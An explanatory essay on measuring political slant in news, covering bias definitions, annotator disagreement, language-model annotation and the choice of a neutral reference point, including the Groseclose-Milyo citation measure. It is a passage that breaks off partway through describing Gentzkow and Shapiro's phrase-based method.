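# Measuring Political Slant in News: Annotation, Disagreement and Ground Truth

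## From news article to bias score

Media bias is a systematic tilt in what news organisations cover or how they cover it. Scholars have studied it since at least the 1950s, traditionally by reading the news and recording what they found. Computer scientists now try to automate this work. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reviews 96 papers from 2019 to 2022 that used computational methods to detect bias. Rating firms such as AllSides and Ad Fontes Media publish charts that place whole news outlets on a line from left to right.

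Most of these scores are meant to measure political slant, the degree to which news content favours one political side over another. Media bias is a wider category, and it need not favour a political side. For example, a newspaper that gives a local flood three pages and a worse flood abroad one paragraph has what Spinde and colleagues call proximity bias.

A detector is any automated system that assigns a bias or slant score to news. Its builders train it on human labels or check it against them, so the score can't be much better than the labels.

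### Slant, inaccuracy and opinion

An article can be accurate and still slanted. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, imagine official figures showing that US unemployment has risen from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", reports that 200,000 more people are out of work, quotes an economist who blames the administration and prints a photograph of a benefits queue in Detroit. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", reports that unemployment inched up by 0.2 percent and quotes a stock-market strategist who thinks it is a good time to buy shares. Both stories are accurate, but the first omits the earlier rate, so its readers can't tell how small the rise was, and the second omits the unemployment rate itself.

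Mullainathan and Shleifer model a newspaper as receiving data *d* and adding a slant *s*, so the news it prints is *n* = *d* + *s*. The sign of *s* gives the direction of the slant, which is up or down or, in politics, left or right. They define bias as the average of (*n* − *d*)². Squaring removes the sign, so two papers that slant the news equally in opposite directions are equally biased. This distinction between slant and bias is useful, but few people who use the words make it.

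Inaccuracy can also occur without slant, as when a reporter mistypes a vote count. The Broadcasting Code of the UK regulator Ofcom (2019) treats "due accuracy" and "due impartiality" as separate duties for news, and defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another.

Open opinion is a separate case, because a columnist who argues for a tax cut favours a side and makes no secret of it. Ofcom allows "personal view" programmes on condition that broadcasters signal them clearly at the outset. Anyone who measures slant in news therefore has to decide whether to count columns, and has to identify them first, which can be difficult. In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) asked three doctoral students in communication to sort 50 articles into news reports, news analysis and opinion. The students' agreement was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than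 chance and 1 means perfect agreement. News analysis seems the likely cause of the disagreement, since it mixes reporting with interpretation.

### Selection and framing

Selection bias is a tilt in the choice of which events, facts or voices the news covers. In the eight days before the 2016 US presidential election, *The New York Times* ran ten front-page articles on Hillary Clinton's use of a private email server. Haider and colleagues grant that the subject arguably deserved coverage, but argue that running so many articles was a choice to dwell on one issue over others, and that such a choice can distort public opinion even when every article is accurate and neutral in tone.

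Framing bias is a slant in the wording, detail, emphasis or context the news gives a subject once an editor has chosen it. In *The Media's Role in America's Exceptional Politics of Inequality*, Bell and Entman (2011) studied US network television coverage of George W. Bush's 2001 and 2003 tax cuts. The networks presented the cuts mainly as a question of economic growth and played down who would gain. Bell and Entman cite an estimate that 36 percent of the benefit went to the richest 1 percent of Americans, nearly the same share as went to the bottom 80 percent.

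Framing and selection can be hard to tell apart. If a journalist writing about the economy reports high inflation but leaves out rising wages, that is framing when the unit is the article and selection when the unit is the fact. Haider and colleagues use this example to explain why they don't label their data as one or the other. Terms also vary between papers. Spinde and colleagues use "framing bias" only for subjective or one-sided words, a much narrower sense than the one here. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) describes an older scheme by D'Alessio and Allen, which distinguishes the choice of stories, the amount of space each party gets, and the opinions that journalists work into their reports.

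An annotator reading a single article can spot a loaded word, but usually can't spot a missing fact, or a story the paper never ran, without something to compare the article with.

### A budget report to work with

Here are three sentences from an invented news report on a budget vote in an invented American state:

> The state Senate voted 22 to 18 on Tuesday for a $48 billion budget that lowers the top income tax rate from 6 to 5 percent. Supporters said the long-overdue relief would bring employers back to the state. The plan also trims $310 million from school aid, which districts had expected to grow.

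Suppose that every figure is correct, that Republicans wrote the budget and cast all 22 votes for it, and that Democrats opposed it. Suppose also that the reporter had a statement from the Democratic leader and an official estimate that two-thirds of the tax cut would go to households earning more than $250,000, but left both out.

One reader will notice "long-overdue relief", which has no quotation marks and so could be the supporters' phrase or the reporter's own. Only supporters speak, and "trims" is a mild verb for a $310 million cut, so this reader thinks the report favours Republicans. Another reader will notice that the passage ends with schools losing money just after top earners have gained some, and that the closing clause makes the loss feel larger than the figure alone would. This reader thinks the report mildly favours Democrats. A third reader sees a routine budget story. All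 three readings are reasonable, but none of the readers knows about the estimate.

### The chain

Slant is what social scientists call a construct, an abstract property that nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, contrast a person's height with their socioeconomic status, which researchers have to infer from things like income, education and occupation. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, name media bias among the abstract and often contested concepts that social scientists have measured for decades. They describe measurement as a sequence in which researchers narrow a broad concept to an explicit definition, build instruments that fit the definition, and then apply them. For news, the sequence has roughly eight steps, and someone makes a choice at each.

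A project first chooses which construct to measure, such as support for a party, a position on taxes and spending regardless of who holds it, or unfairness of any kind. In the invented state, the split over the tax cut follows party lines, so the budget report would probably score similarly on the first two. The scores might differ if some Republicans opposed the cut.

The next step is to write a definition, which determines what counts as evidence. Haider and colleagues define an article's lean as the extent to which it aligns, openly or implicitly, with the viewpoints, policies or concerns of Republicans versus Democrats. Under that definition, the missing Democratic voice in the budget report counts. Spinde (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias*, restricts the task to bias by word choice, which leaves little evidence beyond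 "long-overdue relief" and "trims". Definitions differ this much from dataset to dataset, and *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) collected ratings of the same 300 articles under six of them.

The third link is the sample of texts, defined by the choice of outlets, dates and pages. Haider and colleagues label the 20 most prominent articles on each publisher's homepage at five fixed times a day. Their results therefore describe what publishers feature most prominently and leave out, for example, a budget report buried in a regional section.

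Coders then read the articles and assign labels to them. Coders, whom much of the literature calls annotators, may be specialists, students, paid members of the public or language models. Researchers have to decide how much training and instruction to give them.

The choice of answer scale can hide disagreement between coders. Spinde's classifier uses two answers, biased and neutral, while Haider and colleagues use eleven points, from −5 for a strong Democratic lean to +5 for a strong Republican one. If one coder thinks the budget report mildly favours Republicans and another thinks it mildly favours Democrats, both will answer "biased" on the two-answer scale and appear to agree perfectly. Their disagreement about the direction only shows up on the eleven-point scale.

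Once several coders have answered, the project usually settles on one reference label, which it treats as correct. Many papers call this label "ground truth" or the "gold label", but those terms are too strong. The same answers can produce different labels, depending on how the project combines them. Suppose three coders give the budget report −1, 0 and +3. The mean is about +0.7, a slight Republican lean, while the median is 0. If the project instead converts the answers to left, centre and right and takes a vote, the result is a three-way tie.

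The detector comes seventh. If its builders train it on reference labels, training moves its output only towards those labels. If the project took the median, the detector learns from this example that such a passage is neutral. If the builders instead instruct a ready-made language model, as Haider and colleagues do, they make the choice through the instructions and the human labels they use to check the output.

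The last step is the published score, which often covers far more than one article. AllSides and Ad Fontes rate whole outlets. An average over an outlet's articles also depends on the subjects the outlet covers. In the 2024 data of Haider and colleagues, *The Wall Street Journal* was the most neutral of ten publishers, which they attributed largely to its heavy coverage of business, a less partisan subject than politics. A reader who sees the paper rated "neutral" might easily think the rating describes its political reporting.

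### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent measurements of the same item agree. It is higher when a coder gives the budget report the same label today and next month, or when two coders working separately give it the same label. Validity is the extent to which a score reflects the construct its makers say it measures and supports the way people use it.

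Jacobs and Wallach use height to show that consistent measurements can be inaccurate. Each ruler reading is the true height plus an error, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, and men overstate it more. If a man enters the same exaggerated height on five sites, the figures are consistent, but their average is no closer to his true height than any one of them.

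Reliable labels can still produce a misleading measure of slant. Haider and colleagues had three coders mark whether each of 1,011 news sentences referred to Democrats, Republicans, both or neither. The coders agreed well, with a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.49 when they judged whether a sentence's tone was positive, negative or neutral. But across the ten publishers, the more an outlet's articles leaned Democratic, the more its sentences tended to mention Republicans. A score that treated frequent mentions of Republicans as a sign of Republican slant would therefore rank the outlets in roughly reverse order. Haider and colleagues don't propose such a score. They suspect that partisan outlets spend much of their space attacking the other side, but the count can't show whether this is true because it combines friendly and hostile mentions.

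The budget report illustrates the same point on a small scale. None of its three sentences names a party, so every coder would mark "neither" three times. Agreement would be perfect, but the argument over "long-overdue relief" would remain unresolved.

Validity also depends on how a score is used. Wallach and colleagues stress that an instrument validated in one context may fail in another. Random errors in single labels tend to cancel over thousands of articles, so a score might be accurate enough to compare two outlets over a year but not to justify putting a warning on one article.

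### Why topic is easier

Coders disagree about topics as well. Haider and colleagues had three people assign 512 articles to a list of 33 topics and got a kappa of 0.67, which is good but not perfect. Most of the mismatches concerned articles that fit two headings. American involvement in a foreign conflict, for example, could go under "foreign policy" or "war and international conflict". A project can settle such disputes with a line in the instructions, and it matters little which heading it chooses. Topic labels also rest on facts that anyone can look up. The Senate's journal would show that a budget vote took place on Tuesday, and a coder who filed the report under sport would be wrong.

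No such journal exists for slant. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula, slant is *n* minus *d*, and they know *d* because it is a quantity in their own model. For the budget report, *d* would be the story that an unslanted newspaper would have printed, and there is no copy of it to consult. People tend to use their own opinions instead. Haider and colleagues observe that readers often call an article biased because they disagree with it.

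Outside data sometimes help. Researchers have compared how much news organisations cover crime with official crime rates, and found the two unrelated or even inversely related. This is decent evidence that coverage doesn't simply reflect events, but crime statistics can't show how much coverage a burglary deserves.

Haider and colleagues try to avoid the problem by asking coders which party an article's content aligns with, rather than how far it departs from what it should have been. This seems sensible, because two people who disagree about taxes might well agree that a budget report helps Republicans a little, even if they disagree about whether a fair report would have done the same. The approach has drawbacks, which its designers admit. Left-leaning and right-leaning coders may still judge lean differently. And an article that gives a weak claim and a strong one equal space will look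 neutral, although many critics would call that false balance a form of bias. Some researchers have concluded that content that misleads through bias, without any checkable falsehood, is not a fit subject for scientific study. Haider and colleagues have some sympathy with that view, but think that properties such as topic, tone and lean are still worth measuring, provided nobody treats the measurements as judgments of what the article should have been.

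## Stating what coders should look for

Coders who get no definition of bias will fall back on their own. A written definition replaces those private ideas with a common rule.

BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts), a dataset of 3,700 sentences from US news, limits bias to word choice, where a writer uses a biased word although a neutral one was available. According to Media Bias Research, the group behind it, coders first marked any words or phrases that introduced bias, then labelled the whole sentence biased or non-biased. They were trained to distinguish biased language from language that is merely polarizing. Under these rules, coders should label a sentence such as "The senator, who owns two holiday homes, voted for the tax cut" non-biased, because it has no loaded word.

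The annotators of another dataset, BASIL, would probably have disagreed. Spinde explains that, in addition to biased wording, they marked "informational bias", which covers tangential or speculative material that sways readers' opinion of someone. The mention of the holiday homes fits that description well. The same sentence could be neutral in BABE and biased in BASIL, and both labels would be correct under each dataset's rules.

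### One name, different labels

Wessel, Horych and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing MBIB*, reviewed 322 papers on media bias and found 115 datasets. They warned that unclear definitions can lead researchers to study different biases under one name. Of the datasets, 38 labelled whole articles, 32 labelled sentences and 25 labelled social media posts. In 20 of the datasets, nobody had judged the individual texts, and each article took the rating of its outlet.

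The review set out to build a benchmark, a shared test for detectors, and included 22 datasets. It put BABE and BASIL in the same task, "linguistic bias". The "political bias" task combines Reddit comments, news texts that three annotators had labelled for extreme partisanship, and BIGNEWS, a collection whose labels are AllSides ratings of outlets. BIGNEWS supplies about 2.33 million of the task's 2.35 million texts. Since the review also merged "left" and "right" into "biased", a biased text in this task is nearly always one from an outlet that AllSides places away from the centre. A neutral agency report on a budget vote would count as biased if such an outlet reprinted it.

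BIGNEWS also makes up over 99 percent of the "cognitive bias" task, although Wessel and colleagues describe cognitive bias as something readers introduce when they choose what to read and whom to trust. The same set of labels is therefore used under two task names. Wessel and colleagues knew that BIGNEWS was noisy and reported a second score that weights every dataset equally, which reduces the problem. But anyone who reads only the task's name will misunderstand what a detector has learned from it.

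### Five families of definition

Some definitions give coders little guidance. For example, one quoted in Spinde and colleagues' taxonomy describes media bias as "slanted news coverage or internal bias", which doesn't help a coder who is unsure what slant or bias means. The taxonomy sorts more specific definitions by whether the bias occurs in the language, the context a text provides, the choice of what to report, or the reader's mind. Apart from definitions of bias in the reader's mind, most that a project might use for political slant belong to one of five families.

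| Family | What the coder looks for | What the coder compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | Words that push readers to like or dislike someone | A neutral way to state the same fact |
| Favouring a side | Praise or blame that falls unevenly on parties or ideologies | The article's treatment of the other side |
| Unequal coverage | More stories, space or prominence for one side's concerns | Other articles and comparable events |
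| Framing | A telling that makes one reading of the facts seem obvious | Another reasonable reading of those facts |
| Missing context | Absent facts or voices that a fair reading would need | Knowledge of the subject, or the space each side gets |

The families have subdivisions. Loaded wording includes obvious cases such as one-sided terms, but also what the taxonomy calls epistemological bias, where the choice of verb makes a claim sound more or less credible. An official who "revealed" a shortfall sounds more reliable than one who "claimed" it. Favouring a side can be just as subtle, since a journalist can criticise one party more than the other without endorsing anyone. The families also overlap, since writers often make one reading seem obvious by leaving out a fact.

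The comparisons in the last column matter in practice because a coder can judge loaded wording from a single sentence but usually needs a whole body of news to judge unequal coverage. This may be partly why unequal coverage gets so little attention. Wessel and colleagues found six datasets on the choice of what to report, but five were not public and the sixth had no labels, so they left the subject out of their benchmark.

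### The budget report under two definitions

Two careful coders can reach opposite verdicts on the invented budget report from the previous section. The definitions below paraphrase texts in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*. Its experiment used a six-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to measure agreement with the statement that an article is biased.

Suppose one coder has a definition from the second family, under which an article is biased if its tone, adjectives or conclusions systematically favour or disfavour a party or ideology. The report's one glowing phrase, "long-overdue relief", comes after "Supporters said", so the coder will probably attribute it to them. "Trims" is mild. Nothing here systematically favours or disfavours a side, so 2 would be a sensible answer.

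Suppose another coder has a definition from the last family, under which an article is biased if it mostly gives one side's reasons and evidence and gives the other side little space. The article includes supporters' argument that the budget will bring employers back. It includes no argument from opponents, unless the coder counts the remark that school districts had expected more money, which is barely an argument. This coder should therefore answer 5.

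A third definition, also from the last family, concerns omitted facts that a reader would need. A coder's answer then depends on what they already know. A coder who has seen the official estimate of who would gain from the tax cut will object if the article leaves it out, while one who hasn't may find nothing wrong.

### An experiment with 24 definitions

Martin Wessel, Timo Spinde, Jürgen Pfeffer and Gianluca Demartini tested with readers how much such differences matter. In their experiment, published in August 2026, 354 people in the United States each read six news articles from a pool of 300 and rated every article for four kinds of bias (linguistic, gender, political and context), which gave 8,496 ratings.

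The researchers defined three concepts for each kind of bias. Linguistic bias, for example, could mean biased word choice, grammar that hides who is responsible ("benefits were cut"), or demeaning labels for people. Political bias could mean slanted evaluation, selective coverage of issues, or framing. Context bias could mean omitted facts, uneven treatment of sources, or irrelevant emotional detail. Each concept had a short definition with one example and a long definition with more explanation and three examples, which made six definitions for each kind of bias and 24 in all. Each participant saw only one definition per kind, assigned at random, because someone who saw several might have compared them, which would have distorted the result.

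Ratings of linguistic bias clearly differed depending on how it was defined. They averaged 3.77 when it meant word choice, 3.40 when it meant grammar and 2.97 when it meant demeaning labels. The highest and lowest averages are 0.80 apart, although the researchers' comparison with language models gives the largest shift as 0.84. For political bias, the largest shift was only 0.19. All four effects were statistically significant, but the definition explained just 4.4 percent of the variation in linguistic ratings and 0.3 percent in political ones. Most of the variation came from differences between articles and between readers.

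Length made no detectable difference to ratings of gender, political or context bias, but the long versions raised the average rating for linguistic bias from 3.24 to 3.50. The researchers conclude that the concept matters and added detail mostly doesn't. That seems a fair summary, but the 0.26 increase is larger than the effect of swapping concepts on political bias ratings.

The researchers also measured how much participants agreed when given the same definition. Two to four participants rated about 15 percent of the article-definition pairs. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, next to the largest shift between concepts.

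| Kind of bias | Agreement under one definition | Largest shift, people | Largest shift, four language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.37 to 0.76 |
| Context | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Linguistic | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.08 to 1.47 |
| Gender | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.96 |

People who were more confident in their ratings gave more extreme ones, but showed no sign of agreeing more with each other. The scores of articles near the middle of the scale changed most between definitions, except for context bias, so the choice of definition matters most for borderline cases like the budget report.

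### Why political bias was the most stable

Political bias had both the smallest shift between concepts and the highest agreement within a definition, which is the most useful result for anyone who wants to measure slant. Its shift was only negligibly smaller than that of context bias, so its large lead in agreement is what sets it apart. The researchers suggest that political bias is a relatively shared and stable construct, while linguistic and gender bias are both subjective and sensitive to definition.

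This is encouraging, but it has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps slanted evaluation, selective coverage and framing tend to occur in the same articles, so it matters little which of them readers look for. Or perhaps people think they already know what political bias is and largely ignore the definition. Participants could click to see a definition again, and did so for about 21 percent of the linguistic and context ratings but only 6.5 percent of the political ones. That fits the second explanation, though it doesn't prove it. If the second explanation is right, the ratings are stable because they measure an everyday idea of political bias, and researchers with a more precise idea would have trouble getting coders to apply it.

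Participants also never said which side an article favoured, so their ratings could hide disagreement about direction, just as a two-answer scale does. The researchers found that participants' political orientation had almost no effect on the ratings, but this can't rule out such disagreement. The experiment therefore shows that people roughly agree on how much political bias an article contains, but not whether they would agree as well on its direction.

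The design has other limits. All participants were Americans recruited online, and none were trained coders. Nobody rated the same article twice, so the researchers can't separate real disagreement from carelessness. Reading time fell by 41 percent between the first article and the sixth. The researchers also picked concepts as different as they could defend, so two projects with similar definitions should expect smaller shifts. The field contains many other definitions, though, and some might differ even more.

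The ratings and definitions are publicly available as the Multi-Definition Bias Detection Dataset (MUDD). Its makers advise against using it to train systems that will be deployed to label outlets or journalists as biased.

### Definitions and language models

The same researchers gave all 300 articles and all 24 definitions to four language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and collected 28,800 ratings. The models' ratings shifted more between concepts than people's did, except on gender bias for Llama, which gave almost every article the lowest score. GPT-4o's ratings of political bias shifted by 0.76, four times as much as people's. Prompts therefore need a careful definition of political bias, even though human ratings of it are relatively stable.

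The researchers' explanation is that people bring a broad idea of bias to the task and partly keep it whatever definition they read, while models follow the wording more literally. All four models also gave lower ratings than people did, and they reported nearly the same confidence throughout, so users could not tell from the answers that a different definition might have changed them. GPT-4o and Claude agreed closely with each other but only moderately with people, so checking one model against another could be falsely reassuring.

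These are older models, and the experiment didn't test whether rewording a definition without changing its meaning would have had a similar effect. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested both kinds of change with three newer models and six concepts, such as terrorism and hate speech, though not media bias. Switching to a competing definition changed between 2.9 and 61.0 percent of labels, depending on the concept and model, while paraphrasing a definition changed between 1.4 and 22.2 percent. Switching had the larger effect for every concept and every model, which supports the view that content matters more than wording. But wording can still matter, and *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also reports that labels on interpretive tasks can change a lot between prompts that mean the same thing.

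The 61 percent figure needs a caveat. It comes from Claude Sonnet 5's labeling of fake news, where the texts were single-sentence claims and some definitions required facts about the outlet that published them. Under most definitions, the model gave nearly every claim the same label. Coders will still assign labels when a definition requires information they don't have, unless "can't tell" is one of the answers.

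There is also evidence that models sometimes ignore definitions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attached each definition to the wrong category name in the coding instructions for three sets of political texts. The definition of a rally might appear under "march", for example, and a model that applied the definitions would then label a rally "march". On news reports of protests, the small model Mistral-7B followed the switched definitions 11 percent of the time and kept to the original meaning of the names 56 percent of the time. Training models on human labels made them keep to the original meanings more often and did little to make them follow the definitions.

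This does not necessarily contradict the finding that models follow wording literally, because the tests were different. The definitions of Wessel, Spinde, Pfeffer and Demartini were all plausible meanings of the name they came with, whereas Mishra and colleagues used definitions that conflicted with the name. Mistral-7B is also small and old. A reasonable reading is that a definition can narrow or shift what a model takes a name to mean, but may fail to replace that meaning. A project that defines "political bias" as loaded wording could get labels for something closer to political bias in the ordinary sense.

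### Asking readers about bias

Another way to find a workable definition is to ask readers many different questions and see which ones get consistent answers. Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues (2021), in *Do You Think It's Biased?*, collected 824 questions from 74 earlier studies and cut them down to 48. Each of 663 Americans then read one of 190 articles and answered all 48 questions on scales from −10 to 10. The researchers put questions that drew similar patterns of answers into six groups and kept 21 questions from those groups.

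The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between articles rather than between readers. Readers agreed most on an article's political ideology and on whether it supported or opposed its topic. The figure was 33 to 48 percent for the three topic questions they kept, 14 to 22 percent for the questions about bias, 11 to 15 percent for those about factual accuracy, and below 5 percent for those about the article's influence on people.

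Scores differed widely between individual questions. The question of whether the author opposes or supports a named subject scored 48 percent, while the statement "This article is biased" scored 22 percent, about the same as "This article makes me feel disgusted". For the budget report, this suggests that coders would agree more on whether the article supports the tax cut than on whether it is biased. A question that names a target and offers two directions seems to leave readers less to interpret. The two questions aren't interchangeable, though, because an article can support something openly and fairly.

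Readers also had trouble separating bias from inaccuracy. Articles that scored high on bias tended to score low on accuracy, with a correlation of −0.72. The more biased articles may really have been less accurate, but it seems likely that many readers were expressing a general dislike of an article.

These results are less solid than the number of questions suggests. Each article had only three or four readers on average, one person sorted all the questions, and 20 of the articles came from outlets chosen for their extreme views, which probably made it easier to agree on ideology. Spinde (2025), in *Automated Detection of Media Bias*, still calls the groups preliminary. Even so, the questionnaire and the 2026 experiment used different methods, and both indicate that people agree more about an article's politics than about bias in general.

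### A checklist for definitions

Before coding begins, a written definition should settle the following points.

- What the label measures, under a name that fits. If only loaded wording counts, "loaded wording" is a better name than "political bias".
- Which sides or positions the label refers to, and whether coders record the direction of the slant or only its amount. For the budget report, the sides could be Republicans and Democrats, or supporters and opponents of the tax cut.
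- Which features of the text count as evidence. If uneven sourcing counts, the missing Democratic leader matters. If it doesn't, coders should ignore it.
- What to do with quoted and reported speech, since the verdict on "long-overdue relief" depends on whose phrase it is.
- What doesn't count. Factual errors and open opinion are the obvious candidates, and coders need to hear this explicitly because readers tend to run bias and inaccuracy together.
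- Whether coders may use outside knowledge or look things up, and what they should answer when the text doesn't contain enough information.
- How much evidence is enough. "Systematically" could mean two phrases or ten.
- Whether coders should apply the rule strictly or give their own impression.
- How to treat a few borderline cases. The long definitions in the 2026 experiment only added clear examples, so their small effect says little about the value of difficult ones.
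- The exact text and its version, published with the labels. When Mamaev and colleagues replaced a protest database's 2021 definition with its 2024 revision, the share of texts that models counted as protests fell by between 1.7 and 8.5 percentage points.

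## Choosing the point that counts as unslanted

Researchers can rank outlets from left to right without deciding where neutrality lies. But calling an outlet biased, or giving an article a 0 on a scale from −5 to +5, requires a reference point, which people may choose without realizing it. The usual candidates are the average voter, the midpoint between the parties in the legislature, the average outlet, equal treatment of both parties, and the weight of evidence. The choice among them can change whether the same news counts as slanted.

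### What each zero assumes

Treating the average voter's position as unslanted is appealing because it seems democratic. Groseclose and Milyo (2005) did this in *A Measure of Media Bias*, which judged 20 American outlets. They counted only American voters because Americans were the outlets' main customers, and conceded that nearly all 20 might be right of centre by world standards. This choice assumes that typical opinion is a fair standard for news. A newspaper that reported accurately on a question most voters got wrong could differ from those voters and so count as slanted.

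The midpoint between the parties is a fair standard only if both parties are equally far from a fair position. If one party moved towards an extreme, the midpoint would move half as far, and a newspaper that hadn't changed would appear to lean towards the other party. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, raises a version of this problem for Groseclose and Milyo, who used Congress to locate their average voter. Under their method, outlets would have to change whom they cite after a big congressional election to stay "unbiased".

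Treating the average outlet as unslanted assumes that outlets' slants cancel out. If they all lean the same way, the results won't show it. In a country where the government pressures every newspaper but one, the independent paper would look like the slanted one. The average also depends on which outlets the researchers include, so adding ten conservative websites to a sample would make a plain news agency appear further left.

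Equal treatment means that each party gets the same amount of coverage, praise and blame. Budak, Goel and Rao, for example, had people rate how favourably an article treated each party. The assumption is that both parties have given reporters equal material. Puglisi and Snyder (2015), in *The Balanced US Press*, used a list of 32 political scandals from 1997 to 2007, of which 13 involved Democrats and 19 Republicans. They subtracted a newspaper's stories about Republican scandals from its stories about Democratic ones and divided by the total, so a negative score means that the paper favours Democrats. A paper that ran one story about each scandal would score (13 − 19) / 32, or about −0.19, which is slightly pro-Democratic even though the paper covered every scandal equally. Puglisi and Snyder recognise this and say it isn't clear how to define a neutral position on such a measure.

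The weight of evidence is closest to *d* in Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula, the data before any slant. Using it as the standard requires someone to collect the relevant facts and weigh them. Groseclose and Milyo say journalists should perhaps pursue this ideal ahead of the standard used in their own study, but they think it may be completely infeasible for research, because nobody could list every relevant fact and expert. It works best with official statistics. Groseclose and Milyo describe a study in which Lott and Hassett compared economic headlines with the figures the government had just released. After adjusting for the figures, Lott and Hassett found that nine of ten major newspapers were more likely to run a negative headline when the president was a Republican. But statistics can't settle whether a tax cut is worth $310 million less for schools, so researchers would probably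 fall back on their own opinions.

### Matching citations to Congress

Groseclose and Milyo wanted to place news outlets and politicians on one scale. They started with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal advocacy group, gives members of Congress for their votes, and used a version adjusted for comparison across years and chambers. Higher scores are more liberal. The average Democrat scored 84.3 and the average Republican 16.1.

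They then took a list of 200 think tanks and policy groups, such as the Brookings Institution and the National Rifle Association, and counted how often each member of Congress cited each group between 1993 and 2002. They made the same count for news stories in the 20 outlets, leaving out editorials. They also dropped citations that criticised a group or gave it an ideological label, because they wanted cases where the speaker treated the group as a disinterested expert.

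The model treats each citation as a choice among groups. A member *i* with ADA score *x*ᵢ cites group *j* with probability

*P*(*i* cites *j*) = exp(*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*x*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over all groups. The term *a*ⱼ is the group's general appeal, such as a reputation for good research, and *b*ⱼ is how much its appeal grows as the speaker becomes more liberal. Groseclose and Milyo estimated *b* at 0.038 for Brookings and 0.026 for the American Enterprise Institute. A move of 25 points to the left therefore multiplies the odds of citing Brookings rather than the Institute by exp(0.012 × 25), or about 1.35.

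The formula is the same for an outlet, except that an unknown score *c* replaces *x*. The computer searches for the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make all the observed citations most likely. In effect, each outlet gets the score of a member of Congress who would cite the same mix of groups. An average *New York Times* story had a score close to that of an average speech by Joe Lieberman, a fairly moderate Democratic senator.

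To define the centre, Groseclose and Milyo averaged the scores of House and Senate members for 1995 to 1999, weighting senators by their states' populations and adding imaginary liberal members for Washington, DC, which has no voting members. The average was 50.1, and 18 of the 20 outlets were to the left of it. The five closest to it were, in order, *NewsHour with Jim Lehrer* (55.8), CNN's *NewsNight with Aaron Brown* (56.0), ABC's *Good Morning America* (56.1), the *Drudge Report* (60.4) and Fox News's *Special Report* (39.7), although the differences in their distance from the centre were not statistically significant.

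Groseclose and Milyo also tried a centre of 54.0, taken from the more liberal Congresses of 1975 to 1994. Eighteen outlets were still on the left, but *Special Report* fell from fifth most central to fifteenth. The table adds a third zero point, the average of the 20 outlets. Outlets with positive numbers are to the left of the zero point, and those with negative numbers are to the right.

| Outlet | Distance from 50.1 (voter, 1995–99) | Distance from 54.0 (voter, 1975–94) | Distance from 62.6 (average outlet) |
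|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | +23.6 | +19.7 | +11.1 |
| *USA Today* | +13.3 | +9.4 | +0.8 |
| *NewsHour* | +5.7 | +1.8 | −6.8 |
| *Special Report* | −10.4 | −14.3 | −22.9 |

The order never changes, but *NewsHour* switches sides and *USA Today* goes from clearly liberal to almost exactly neutral.

### The dispute over the citation measure

Nyhan's main objection is that reporters and politicians cite groups for different reasons. A reporter may call the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities because its analysts understand the tax code, while a politician may just want a group that agrees with him. If more of the recognised experts work at liberal groups, reporters will cite those groups more than Congress does, whatever the reporters' politics. Marketing could also make the press look liberal by comparison, because the conservative Heritage Foundation puts a lot of effort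 into influencing legislators, who may cite it more as a result.

Groseclose and Milyo anticipated the point about expertise. When they adjusted for signs of scholarly quality, such as staff with titles like "researcher" or "economist", the average outlet's score moved by less than three points. Nyhan answers that some activist groups have copied these signs, so the adjustment may not capture expertise. Groseclose and Milyo also note that three of the four moderators of the 2004 election debates came from their three most central outlets, and ask why both campaigns would have agreed to this if those outlets were slanted. The choice of moderators is suggestive, but a campaign might trust a particular journalist without trusting the whole outlet.

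The results also depend on the period and on a few heavily cited groups. Gasper (2011), in *Shifting Ideologies?*, reanalysed the data in four-year windows and found that every outlet he examined looked more moderate or conservative in the later years. In a passage quoted in Good Authority's *More on the Groseclose-Milyo Measure of Media Bias* (2011), he reports that leaving out one group, the National Taxpayers Union, lowered the scores by nearly nine points on average. Members of Congress had cited that group 566 times and the outlets only 63 times. A nine-point drop would take the original average from 62.6 to about 54, the more liberal of the two centres that Groseclose and Milyo considered.

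The zero point is also a problem because, as Puglisi and Snyder point out in VoxEU, Groseclose and Milyo compared outlets directly with politicians but relied on an assumption to compare them with voters. Gross, Shalizi and Gelman (2011), in *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, add that Congress may not represent voters well, for instance because candidates need large donations. They claim only that nobody has shown Congress to be representative. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, however, had considerable confidence in the results, according to The American Prospect.

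The citation measure seems a reasonable way to rank outlets roughly, but weak evidence of how far any of them is from the centre.

### Scoring partisan phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured slant using language instead of citations. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats, referring to the same tax, said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The researchers used differences like this one to score 433 daily newspapers.

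1. They counted every two-word and three-word phrase in the 2005 record of Congress, by speaker, after removing very common words.
2. They discarded phrases that newspapers hardly ever or constantly use. From the rest, they kept the 1,000 with the highest chi-squared values. This statistic is large when the parties use a phrase at clearly different rates and chance is an unlikely explanation.
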